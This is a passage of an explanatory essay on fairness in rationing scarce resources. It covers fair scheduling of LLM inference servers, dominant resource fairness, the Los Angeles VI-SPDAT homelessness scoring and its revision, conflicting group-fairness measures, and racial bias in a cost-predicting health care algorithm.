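| Scheduler | Average service gap | Largest service gap | Tokens per second |
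|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 144 | 340 |
| Limit of 20 requests a minute | 196 | 447 | 694 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 694 | 747 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 252 | 368 | 779 |

The strictest limit produced the most equal service by refusing so many requests that the server handled 56 per cent fewer tokens than under the Virtual Token Counter. This is levelling down, like leaving the clinic's places empty to equalise two groups. The case for a limit of 20 is stronger, because its average gap was also smaller than the Virtual Token Counter's and the server handled only 11 per cent fewer tokens. The Virtual Token Counter gave the most equal service of the schedulers that kept the server fully busy.

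The benefit to light users is clearer in response times. A few clients sending more than their share sharply raised everybody's waits under first come, first served, but only their own waits under the Virtual Token Counter. In a separate test with artificial traffic, response times barely changed for a client sending 30 requests a minute while another client's traffic grew past half of the server's capacity.

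The replay is weaker evidence about people because each "client" was one of the language models on the website. The uneven traffic reflected how popular the models were, and people who share a server may behave differently.

### Disputes over what to equalise

Counting tokens is only one way to measure service. Sheng and colleagues timed requests of different lengths on their own chip and fitted a formula to the results. For a request with p input and q output tokens, the cost was

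h = 2.1p + q + 0.04pq + 0.032q² + 11.46

By this formula, A's request counts as about 75,100 and B's as about 1,040. The ratio is 72 to one instead of ten to one, so B would get 72 requests for each of A's. The scheduler's design allows either measure. Its advantage in the Chatbot Arena test was smaller with this formula. Its average gap was 369, compared with 457 for first come, first served.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equinox*, object that no single count can stand for both what users experience and what the hardware spends. Two clients may receive equal numbers of tokens while one waits much longer. Their scheduler, Equinox, therefore keeps two counters for each client. With equal priority for all clients, a request raises the user counter by

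(input tokens + 4 × output tokens) / (1 + 0.1 × time from submission to completion)

A slow request thus counts for less, which moves a client who has waited a long time up the order. The resource counter rises with the request's estimated speed in tokens per second, multiplied by the share of the chip it keeps busy. Equinox serves the client with the lowest weighted sum of the two counters. It needs these figures before a request runs, so it uses small prediction models to estimate the answer's length and takes the rest from past measurements.

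Equinox processed up to 1.3 times as many tokens as the Virtual Token Counter and cut the wait for the first token by up to 60 per cent. Wei and colleagues also report a 13 per cent improvement in fairness, but they measured it by how evenly clients scored on Equinox's own combined counter, which other schedulers do not try to equalise. A test that compared weighted tokens is more convincing. In that test, the average gap between two clients was 151 under Equinox and 1,106 under the Virtual Token Counter. Giving the Virtual Token Counter the same length predictions reduced its gap only to 1,004.

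The operator still has to choose how to weight Equinox's two counters. Putting 90 per cent of the weight on the user counter made waiting times most equal, but throughput was 20 per cent lower than with equal weights. With equal weights, the evenness of waiting times fell by 23 per cent. Wei and colleagues chose 70 per cent for the user counter and 30 per cent for the hardware counter.

A deadline is another possible standard. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FairBatching*, give every token of an answer a due time:

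due time = arrival + target wait for the first token + j × target time per token

Here j is the token's position in the answer. With targets of 500 and 50 milliseconds, token 20 is due 1.5 seconds after the request arrives. If the server is ready to write it after 0.9 seconds, the request has 0.6 seconds of slack. FairBatching fills each batch first with answers that are about to miss a due time, then with new prompts, and finally with answers that have slack.

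FairBatching addresses unfairness between requests at different stages. When Lyu and colleagues tested an existing method that puts every unfinished answer into every batch, the answers under way were together at least 1,000 tokens ahead of schedule, while new users were waiting too long for their first word. In one comparison, FairBatching cut the longest wait among the fastest 99 per cent of requests from 4.6 seconds to 2.0, and answers still arrived at the target speed. The number of requests that met both targets rose by 20.0 per cent on a single machine and 54.3 per cent on a cluster. With looser targets of 2 seconds and 200 milliseconds, the single-machine gain disappeared.

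One version of FairBatching also refuses new requests when the server is nearly full. It served 2.11 requests a second on time, compared with 1.10 for the best existing method, even with every refusal counted as a failure. Admitted requests get good service because the server turns others away, although a larger system can send those to another machine. Neither version limits how much of the server one client can use, so a client with 600 requests gets 600 sets of deadlines.

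*Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (Yao and Zhou, 2026) examines how requests in a batch affect each other's speed. The time for each step depends largely on the request with the most text in memory, so a short request slows down when it shares a batch with a long one. The paper's scheduling rule requires that requests in a batch never differ in progress by more than a fixed number of tokens. The scheduler starts with the longest requests and fits short ones around them as far as this limit allows.

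This method achieves at least three quarters of the best throughput possible under the same limit if all the requests are waiting at the start. Yao and Zhou prove that no deterministic scheduler can guarantee more than about 62 per cent of the best throughput when requests keep arriving. In a simulation with 2,000 real conversations and batches of 16, the method's throughput was between 262 and 276 tokens per unit of time, depending on the limit, compared with 216 for first come, first served. The average time to completion fell from 62 units to between 53 and 56.

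Yao and Zhou state that their fairness concerns the use of resources and is distinct from ethical fairness. The distinction matters because their rule compares requests regardless of who sent them. The rule would be fully satisfied even if one client filled every batch with requests at similar stages.

### Sharing several resources at once

Reading prompts mainly uses a chip's computing units, while writing answers mainly uses its memory. When two clients need these in different proportions, both can sometimes gain from an unequal split. The best-known rule for such cases is dominant resource fairness, which Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed for shared computer clusters in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011).

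*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) gives an example with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory. Memory is user 1's dominant resource, meaning the resource that each task uses the largest share of. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors, which is 1/3 of the total, and 1 gigabyte, so user 2's dominant resource is processors.

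The rule gives both users the same share of their dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible. If user 1 runs y tasks and user 2 runs z, then 2y/9 must equal z/3, and y + 3z can be at most 9. The solution is y = 3 and z = 2, so user 1 gets 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, and user 2 gets 6 processors and 2 gigabytes. Each has two thirds of their dominant resource.

Dominant resource fairness has four properties, all of which the example illustrates:

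- Nobody does worse than with an equal split. Half of everything would let user 1 run 2.25 tasks and user 2 run 1.5.
- Nobody envies anyone else. With user 2's share, user 1 could run only half a task, and with user 1's share, user 2 could run one.
- There is no waste. Four gigabytes are left over, but neither user can do anything with them without more processors.
- Nobody gains by lying about what they need. If user 1 claimed to need 2 processors per task, the rule would give this user 4.5 processors and 9 gigabytes, enough for only 2.25 real tasks.

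Lying fails in general when everyone needs some of every resource. If the lie lowers the common share, the liar gets less of their own dominant resource. If it raises the common share, everyone else takes more of the resource that had run out, leaving less for the liar.

These guarantees can greatly reduce total output. Suppose 100 users share processors and memory. One needs only processors, one needs only memory, and the other 98 need both in equal proportion. If total output is the sum of each user's share of their dominant resource, the highest possible total is 2, which requires giving all the processors and memory to the two users who each need only one of them. Dominant resource fairness gives each user a share of 1/99, for a total of about 1.01. Parkes and colleagues show that with m resources the total can fall to about 1/m of the best possible. They also show that the worst case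 is the same for any rule that guarantees each user at least the value of an equal split, prevents envy or ensures that users gain nothing by lying. But in this example, maximizing the total leaves 98 people with nothing, so the lost output is a weak argument against dominant resource fairness.

The example also assumes that tasks can be divided. If half a task is useless, as half an answer often is, Parkes and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid waste, leave every user at least as well off as an equal split would, and ensure that nobody gains by lying. They offer a rule that meets the first two conditions and under which no user would prefer another's share once one task's worth of resources was removed from it.

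### Clients, urgency and weights

Every rule for sharing resources among clients needs a list of clients. If ten people share a server and one of them opens ten accounts, the server has 19 clients, and that person can take 53 per cent of the capacity instead of 10. The proof that clients cannot gain by lying covers false statements about needs but not false identities. The opposite problem arises when a company with a thousand employees uses one account and receives the same share as a hobbyist. Sheng and colleagues allow a client to be a user or a customised version of a model, and the mathematics is the same in either case.

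Token counters also don't record what a request is for. A doctor's request to summarise a patient's history counts the same as someone else's request for a limerick if the two requests are the same length. FairBatching could give the doctor an earlier deadline, but somebody would have to decide who deserves one. If users could mark their own requests urgent for free, most would have a reason to do so. Charging for urgency would discourage that but favour people with more money.

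Even the weights on tokens favour some clients over others. Suppose one client sends long documents and wants short answers (1,000 tokens in, 100 out), and another sends short prompts and wants long answers (100 in, 1,000 out). If an output token counts twice as much as an input token, as in the tests of the Virtual Token Counter, the first client gets 1.75 requests for each one the second gets. If it counts four times as much, as in Equinox, the first client gets 2.9. Both factors follow companies' prices, so the definition of equal service depends partly on what companies choose to charge.

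Clients can have weights too. In the slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues suggest assigning weights "according to importance" but don't say who judges importance. When Sheng and colleagues gave four overloaded clients weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the clients received service in close to those ratios. An operator could set the weights by subscription tier, by medical need or by lot. The scheduler would then limit the gap in service per unit of weight, so a client with weight 20 could receive twenty times as much service as a client with weight 1 without breaking the guarantee.

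## Scoring homeless people for housing in Los Angeles

Unlike a server's time, an apartment can't be divided among everyone who asks for it. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that in January 2024 more than 75,000 people in Los Angeles County were homeless, while the housing system had 22,266 permanent units, most of them occupied. Many people need permanent supportive housing, which combines an apartment with services such as mental health care. According to *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing* (Stern, 2024), the county needed about four more of these places for every one available, and about 17,000 people were waiting.

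### From the survey to an apartment

In the 1980s and 1990s, American homeless services mostly used queues or lotteries. In 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began requiring communities that receive its funding to assess everyone in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. Los Angeles chose a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which two consulting groups released in 2013.

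A case manager asks the questions and adds up a score from 0 to 17. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System* explains that the adult survey has 16 components worth one point each, and that people aged 60 or over get one more point. Some components combine several questions. For example, someone gets one point for "risk of harm" if they have been attacked since becoming homeless, have threatened to hurt themselves or another person, or both.

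The consultants recommended supportive housing for people who scored 8 or more, and rapid rehousing, a short-term rent subsidy, for those who scored 4 to 7. People with lower scores qualified only for other services.

When an apartment becomes vacant, a worker called a matcher looks for someone who meets its conditions. Funders reserve many apartments for particular groups, such as veterans, older people or people with HIV. Matchers usually gave priority to the highest scorers among those who qualified. In The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing*, two matchers said they began with people who scored 17, 16 or 15. In the housing authority's records, more than 33 per cent of adults who scored 17 had been matched and were waiting to move in, compared with less than 9 per cent of those who scored 11. These figures leave out people who had already moved in, because the records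 show only each person's latest status.

A person's score also depended on who asked the questions. Debra Gatlin, who finds housing for clients of the county's mental health department, met a man who had scored 6 in earlier surveys. Gatlin put him at ease, and he scored 16. The authority told case managers not to reveal the scores or how they worked, so people who hid a drug problem from a stranger could not know that this lowered their score by a point. Some case managers knew how the scoring worked, and one matcher said that a few were "notorious" for giving all their clients a 17. The secrecy rule therefore disadvantaged people who distrusted the interviewer and people whose case managers were new or scrupulous.

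### Whether the scores measured vulnerability

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, obtained the authority's survey records and analysed 139,931 assessments from 2016 to 2022. White people were more likely than Black or Latino people to receive a high score, which for adults meant 12 or more.

| Share with a high score in 2021 | Adult survey | Youth survey |
|---|---|---|
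| White | 39% | 67% |
| Latino | 35% | 56% |
| Black | 33% | 46% |

The gaps narrowed only slightly when The Markup adjusted for year, area, sex, age and military service. No single question explained the gaps, because Black adults received fewer points than White adults on every component. The largest difference was on substance use, where 35 per cent of White adults and 24 per cent of Black adults got a point.

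These figures do not prove that the survey was biased, because an accurate survey would give White homeless people higher scores if they were in more danger. To find out whether they were, researchers needed to know what happened to people afterwards.

For the USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), a study for the housing authority, a team from USC and UCLA linked 71,747 surveys from 2015 to 2018 with county records. The team counted people as having come to harm if, within two years, they went to a county hospital or emergency room, had a mental health crisis, were diagnosed with addiction, were jailed or put on probation, or died.

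The team measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen person who came to harm had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who did not. The VI-SPDAT ranked them correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin flip.

To test for bias, the team looked only at people who did come to harm. If p is the chance of harm that a tool predicts for a person, then

miss rate = the average of (1 − p) over everyone in the group who came to harm

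If three such people had predicted chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the miss rate would be 50 per cent. Under the VI-SPDAT, the miss rate was 54 per cent for White people, and it was 5.9 points higher for Black people and 3.2 points higher for Latino people. So the survey underestimated the danger to Black and Latino people more than the danger to White people, and a real difference in risk between the groups would not explain this.

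The test depends on the list of harms, and several of them reflect contact with a public agency as well as a person's condition. Someone who falls ill but avoids hospitals may never appear in the data. Arrests do appear, so if the police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct, the data overstate how much more vulnerable Black people are.

It is also unclear whether the biased scores kept Black people from getting homes. Black people made up 51 per cent of those who moved into supportive housing between 2016 and 2018, a larger share than they would have had under any of the score cut-offs the team examined. The authority told The Markup that the bias did not show up in placements. Other considerations may have offset the bias, since 14 per cent of people in supportive housing had no VI-SPDAT score. But a group's share of the housing does not show whether its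 most vulnerable members received it.

### The revised questionnaire

The USC and UCLA team then built a shorter survey. They used a statistical model to select nine questions and assign each one points according to how well it predicted harm. An advisory board, which included people who had been homeless and staff who worked with them, thought nine questions were too few and asked the team to restore others, bringing the total to 19. The board also reworded questions that sounded accusing.

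| Tool | Accuracy (50% = coin flip) | Extra miss rate for Black people | Extra miss rate for Latino people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 54% | 5.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Revised survey | 60% | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |

A version of the survey designed only for accuracy was 64 per cent accurate but still favoured White people, so the team gave up four points of accuracy to nearly close the racial gaps. A much larger model that also used people's health, benefit and criminal records reached 83 per cent. The revised survey therefore makes errors largely because a short interview provides so little information.

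The most heavily weighted question is whether the police have held the person for more than 24 hours in the past six months. A yes is worth five points, while a recent hospital stay is worth one. Recent detention probably predicts further trouble with the law, one of the listed harms. A different list of harms might have given sick people higher priority.

The USC Center for AI in Society recommended giving priority to people who score 17 or more on the new scale, which has a different range from the old one. About 5 per cent of people in the old records would have reached that score, whereas more than 60 per cent had reached the old priority threshold of 8. Only 12 per cent of people moved into supportive housing within two years of taking the survey, so at least 48 per cent had priority under the old threshold but did not get a place in that time.

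The authority changed its rules before it had a new survey. The investigation prompted the Los Angeles city council to vote unanimously to ask for a reform plan by April 2023. The authority had still not delivered one when The Markup followed up a year after its first report. But it had stopped ranking people strictly by score for supportive housing, so anyone who scored 8 or more could receive priority, depending on other factors. It had also dropped the scoring requirement for temporary shelter and time-limited rent subsidies.

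Another factor was whether a person already had the documents needed to move in, such as an identity card. This rule fills apartments faster, but it disadvantages people who have lost them, which can easily happen to someone who sleeps outside.

According to Stern, the authority planned in December 2024 to start using the revised survey for supportive housing by January 2025. In 2025 Johnston and colleagues wrote that the authority's policy was to use a revised VI-SPDAT, with the score deciding who is eligible instead of who comes first. The evidence for the revised survey comes from rescoring old answers and from a pilot with 49 clients and 18 case managers, who mostly liked it. Neither can show whether the revised survey changes who gets housing. Rescoring old answers may also underestimate the new scores, because people who feel safer will probably admit to more problems. If they do, more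 than 5 per cent would reach 17.

### The most vulnerable or those who would gain most

Even if a vulnerability score were perfectly accurate, it would not settle whether the most vulnerable people should be housed first. Reba Stevens, a member of the advisory board who was homeless for 21 years, thinks they should not always be. Stevens lost a home at 19 and would have had a low score then. Over the following years, Stevens went through drug use, jail and domestic violence, which would all have raised the score. Stevens complained to Stern that people have to be "broke down and shattered" before the system will help them.

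Eric Rice, who led the USC and UCLA project, compared the system to an emergency room that must treat severe bleeding before a sprained ankle. He conceded that in this case the people with sprained ankles will eventually bleed too. Other board members sympathised with Stevens but concluded that HUD's rules required them to put the most vulnerable first. A HUD representative could not confirm whether an agency that did not put them first would lose its funding.

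Stevens's argument can support two rules. An agency could house the people most likely to do well in an apartment, or the people an apartment would help most. Someone who has just lost a job may do very well in supportive housing but might have recovered almost as well without it.

Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, designed a rule for Los Angeles that estimates each person's chance of staying out of homelessness under each kind of help. From each estimate, it subtracts an amount representing how much good the same place could do for someone else, which is higher when places are scarcer. The person joins the queue for the option with the highest result.

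The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

| | No housing | Rent subsidy | Supportive housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Person A's chance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Person A's chance minus price | 0.50 | **0.52** | 0.45 |
| Person B's chance | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Person B's chance minus price | 0.30 | 0.27 | **0.40** |

Person A has a 0.75 chance of doing well in supportive housing, and person B has a 0.70 chance. But supportive housing raises B's chance by 0.40 and A's by only 0.25, so B joins the queue for it and A joins the queue for a subsidy.

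Tang and colleagues trained the rule on people who took the survey from 2015 to 2017 and tested it on those who took it in 2018 and 2019. Supportive housing was available for fewer than 9 per cent of people, and a rent subsidy for about 14 per cent.

| Rule | Estimated share who stay out of homelessness for two years |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets housing | 54.25% |
| Cut-offs on the VI-SPDAT score | 59.80% |
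| What the agencies actually did | 59.46% |
| Learned rule | 62.53% |
| Learned rule, with minorities at least as likely as White people to get housing | 62.51% |
| Learned rule, with minorities at least as likely as White people to do well | 62.53% |
| Same rule with perfect knowledge of the test group | 63.45% |

The learned rule would help about 500 more people a year to leave homelessness. The actual placements raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points, and the learned rule would have raised it by 8.3. With perfect knowledge, the available housing could have raised it by at most 9.2 points. Even then, more than a third of people would have become homeless again.

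These are estimates from a model, because nobody can observe how a person would have done with help they did not get. Success in the records also means no later contact with shelters or street outreach, so somebody who left the county or went to prison would count as a success.

Tang and colleagues found that the most vulnerable people also tended to gain the most from housing, so their rule, which gives priority by benefit, favoured them too. If that is right, Stevens's and Rice's positions differ less in practice than in principle. But the comparison with VI-SPDAT cut-offs is weak evidence on whether priority should depend on benefit or vulnerability, because the VI-SPDAT score barely predicts harm and so is a poor measure of vulnerability.

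Los Angeles officials decided not to use a matching algorithm for now. Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who shape the county's housing policy and showed them the learned rule as an example. Most were open to such a tool if people stayed involved in the decisions, and only one opposed it both before and after the interview. This evidence is weaker because Rice and another designer of the rule were among the researchers, and a contact at the authority helped recruit the participants.

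Several participants distrusted the records an algorithm would learn from, calling them "horrible", "messy" or "inaccurate a lot of times". The records do not always show which disability a person has, though an amputee with a prosthetic leg and a person with schizophrenia need different kinds of help. Others pointed out that apartments also differ and that clients can refuse them.

### Improvement and regret

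The interviews also revealed a disagreement about what a fair result for different groups would be. Before turning to it, one should see how much can depend on the starting point of a comparison. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, compare two measures of how well an agency has served somebody. Let u be the person's chance of staying out of homelessness with the service they received, u_min their chance with the service that suits them worst, and u_max their chance with the one that suits them best. Then

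improvement = u − u_min

regret = u_max − u

Improvement fairness requires the same average improvement in every group, and regret fairness the same average regret. Both sound reasonable. But when the two measures are added, u cancels out:

improvement + regret = u_max − u_min

This holds for every person, so it also holds for the average of any group. If two groups have equal average improvement and equal average regret, then improvement plus regret is also equal, so the groups must have the same average gap between best and worst service. If their average gaps differ, no allocation rule can equalize both improvement and regret.

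Suppose that the best service raises a family's chance by 0.4 over the worst one, but a single adult's chance by only 0.2.

| What the agency does | Families' improvement | Single adults' improvement | Families' regret | Single adults' regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalises improvement | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Equalises regret | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Does something in between | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

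In the last row, the agency favours families by one measure, because they have improved more, but single adults by the other, because families are further from their best result. The measures conflict whenever families' lead in improvement is more than 0 and less than 0.2, the difference between the two gaps.

The contradiction would remain even with more housing. If everyone received their best service, regret would be zero in both groups, but families would have improved by 0.4 and single adults by 0.2. But the difference would matter less because nobody could have been served better.

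Mashiat and colleagues looked for the contradiction in the records of 3,375 households in a US metropolitan area from 2007 to 2014. Each household had received an emergency shelter bed, rapid rehousing, or transitional housing, which lasts up to two years and includes intensive support. An earlier study had estimated how likely each household would be to return to homeless services after each of the three types of help.

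In these records, households without children had the larger average gap, 0.07 compared with 0.04 for households with children, which is the reverse of the example. The actual placements favoured households without children by 0.013 on improvement, but households with children by 0.016 on regret. These two figures add up to 0.029, which matches the difference between the average gaps apart from rounding. The placements also favoured Black men over White men on improvement, but White men over Black men on regret.

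These differences are small, between one and two percentage points, and come from a model's estimates. They show that an ordinary agency's placements can look biased in opposite directions, but not that either group suffered a serious injustice.

Anyone who measures fairness by improvement rather than regret must still choose between absolute and proportional gains. Suppose one person's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and another's from 0.6 to 0.75. The second person has the larger absolute gain (0.15 against 0.10), but the first has the larger proportional gain (50 per cent against 25). Mashiat and colleagues show that this choice can also change which group seems to fare better.

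### Equal access and equal results

Johnston and colleagues showed interview participants two versions of the learned rule. One gave racial groups equal access to supportive housing, and the other gave them equal rates of leaving homelessness. The participants disagreed about which was better. One participant preferred equal access because the records might contain little information about groups that had rarely received housing. Another objected that not everybody needs supportive housing.

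An agency would like to achieve both, but Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, prove that this is possible only in special cases. Suppose that an agency meets demographic parity by housing the same share p of groups A and B. Let b be the share of a group that would stay out of homelessness without help, and e the average amount by which housing raises that chance. If the people who get housing benefit as much as their group does on average, then

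a group's success rate = b + p · e

The two groups have the same success rate only if

p · (e_B − e_A) = b_A − b_B

Suppose 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B would do well without help. If the agency can house half of each group, housing must raise B's chances by 20 percentage points more than A's to close the 10-point gap. If it can house only a tenth of each group, the difference must be 100 points, which is impossible because B's average chance can rise by at most 50 points, from 50 per cent to 100. Equal access and equal results therefore become harder to combine as housing gets scarcer.

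The agency could give up equal access and house more people from B, but even that may not make the groups' success rates equal. Suppose that each group has 1,000 members, housing raises anyone's chance of success by 40 percentage points, and there are 200 apartments. If all of them go to B, its success rate rises to 58 per cent, still below A's 60. With 400 apartments, the agency could reach 63 per cent in both groups by giving 325 to B and 75 to A, but members of A would then be less than a quarter as likely as members of B to get an apartment.

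A perfect vulnerability score does not solve the problem, because it predicts how people will fare without housing, not how much housing will help them. Suppose an agency houses everyone whose chance of doing well without housing is 20 per cent. If housing raises that chance to 70 per cent for people in group A but only to 50 per cent for people in group B, perhaps because landlords or employers treat them worse, the groups will have different outcomes even though the score was accurate for everyone. Something similar may have happened in Los Angeles. A committee of the housing authority found in 2018 that Black people received housing at the same rate as White people but returned to homelessness more often than any other group.

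Jo and colleagues show that an agency can come closer to equal results if it also considers how much each person would benefit, and closer still if it considers their group. Considering race may be illegal, however, because the law bars many institutions from using it in such decisions and treats doing so as discrimination. The fair versions of Tang and colleagues' rule use race to adjust the price the rule assigns to housing for each group, so two people with the same history but different races could end up in different queues.

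In Tang and colleagues' test, the version that aimed for equal access also met their standard for results. This does not contradict the proof, because their standards required only that minorities do at least as well as White people, which is easier to satisfy than equality. The fairness rule lowered the best total only slightly, from 62.53 to 62.51. The ratio of the first total to the second, called the price of fairness, was about 1.0003.

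### Whether an agency can simply choose

A natural reply to these results is that an agency does not have to satisfy every measure, but can choose one, explain why, and let the public judge. The USC Center for AI in Society takes roughly this view, arguing that communities must decide what they value and design their allocation systems to match.

The reply removes the logical problem. An agency that has announced regret fairness does not contradict itself when single adults improve less than families, as they do in the second row of the earlier table, and it can tell the single adults that they had less to gain. If it had announced improvement fairness instead, it would have to explain to families why they ended up 0.3 short of their best result while single adults ended up only 0.1 short. Neither explanation is absurd, and announcing the choice at least lets the losing group object before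 the apartments are gone.

However, a local agency may not be free to make the choice. HUD tells agencies to put the most vulnerable people first, but as Mashiat and colleagues point out, it judges their work by how many people return to homelessness. An agency that openly chose one aim would risk a poor record on the other. Whoever makes the choice must also specify which groups to compare, because placements that give Black and White people equal improvement can still give unequal improvement to people with and without children.

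Equal access is the easiest of these measures for an outsider to check, because anyone with the records can count how many people in each group got an apartment, but it reveals the least about whether the housing helped. To calculate improvement or regret, an agency must estimate how each household would have fared with services it did not receive. If its model underestimates how much one group would gain from the best service, that group's regret will look smaller than it is, and the agency may call its allocations fair when they are not.

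The authority could publish its aim and its results by group, but it also has to withhold the points for each answer. If everyone knew which answers raise a score, more people would give those answers, and some of the policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed believed that inflated scores were already common. Without the points, however, an applicant would still be unable to check a particular refusal.

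Finally, an agency's chosen measure may not determine who moves in. One policymaker said that when a politician called about a particular client, staff had to house that person whatever the score. Jo and colleagues report that caseworkers in Los Angeles have described Black clients who were recommended for housing but found no landlord willing to accept them. An agency's recommendations could therefore meet its standard even if the resulting tenancies did not, which is a reason to publish separate figures for recommendations, tenancies and returns to homelessness.

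## A care programme with a fixed number of places, and what fairness tools do with it

The Los Angeles housing survey ranked people poorly partly because a short interview reveals little. Hospitals have far more information about their patients, but a score based on good records can still put the wrong people first if it predicts the wrong thing.

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to help decide who gets a place. Such tools score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital.

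### Predicting cost instead of illness

The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later health. The software did not use race, yet at the cut-off score Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia showed a similar pattern, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses cannot easily explain the gap.

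The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from seeing a doctor, for instance if they can't get there or leave work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. Costs can be low because a patient is healthy or because the patient gets too little treatment, and the software could not distinguish between the two.

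The team then trained new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the target, which is the outcome a predictor learns to estimate. When the target was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients in the top 3 per cent were Black, compared with 26.7 per cent when the target was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. In a programme with 1,000 places, this change would give Black patients 126 more places and White patients 126 fewer, because the total is fixed.

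The study's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure comes from a simulation in which the team replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital could copy this procedure, because it relies on illnesses recorded after the selection. It also passes over White patients below the cut-off who may be just as sick. The 26.7 per cent figure is a better guide to the effect of changing the target.

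The next table compares actual enrolment, which depended partly on doctors' decisions, with simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| Way of filling the places | Share of places going to Black patients | Share of all costs covered | Share of all chronic conditions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Random draw among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
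| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Doctors corrected very little of the bias, since the patients they chose were only 0.9 percentage points more likely to be Black than patients drawn at random from those with similar scores. Selecting by predicted illness instead of predicted cost covered about 60 per cent more chronic conditions, so the hospital could have treated more illness while giving Black patients more places.

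The programme was partly meant to save money, so predicting cost made some sense. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on routine care. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore suggest that even a hospital concerned with its budget might do better to predict the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

### What has happened since 2019

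According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that predicted risk more fairly and more accurately, though their original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. But the approach was common. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

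In 2020 Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes this request and discusses a kidney-function formula that used race. The formula assumed that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people, which could limit Black patients' access to transplants. Removing race from the formula would remove that assumption, but the care-management software was biased even though it had never used race.

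*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method for detecting a bad target early. Its developers tried it on the hospital's cost and illness data and needed only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, to identify the least biased of three targets. Someone still has to propose a better target before the method can identify it.

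### Several reasonable targets

Often no single target is obviously right. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measured how much the choice of target matters when capacity is fixed. They used a public version of the hospital's data, which imitates the real records to protect patients' privacy, and predicted total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. For most outcomes, the share accounted for by the top 3 per cent of patients varied by no more than five percentage points between predictors. But the share of Black patients in that top 3 per cent varied by more than ten points.

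A hospital can also mix targets by putting the predictions on a common scale and taking a weighted average:

score = α₁ · total cost + α₂ · avoidable cost + α₃ · chronic conditions

The weights are at least zero and add up to one. Public agencies already combine predictions this way. A tool that ranks homeless people for housing in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adds up each person's predicted chances of a mental health admission, a jail booking and at least four emergency-room visits.

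A mixture of targets can select people whom none of the targets would select alone. Suppose there is one place and two targets. A young patient scores 1.0 on the first target and 0 on the second, an old patient scores 0 and 1.0, and a middle-aged patient scores 0.6 on both. The middle-aged patient ranks second on each target, but gets the place when the targets are weighted equally, with a score of 0.6 against 0.5 for each of the others.

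Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that changing the weights could change the decision for nearly 5 per cent of patients. Switching between almost equally accurate models while keeping one target could change only about 1 to 2 per cent of decisions, although the comparison is rough because the two figures have different denominators. When the hospital selected 10 per cent of patients, more than half of those selected kept their places under every choice of weights.

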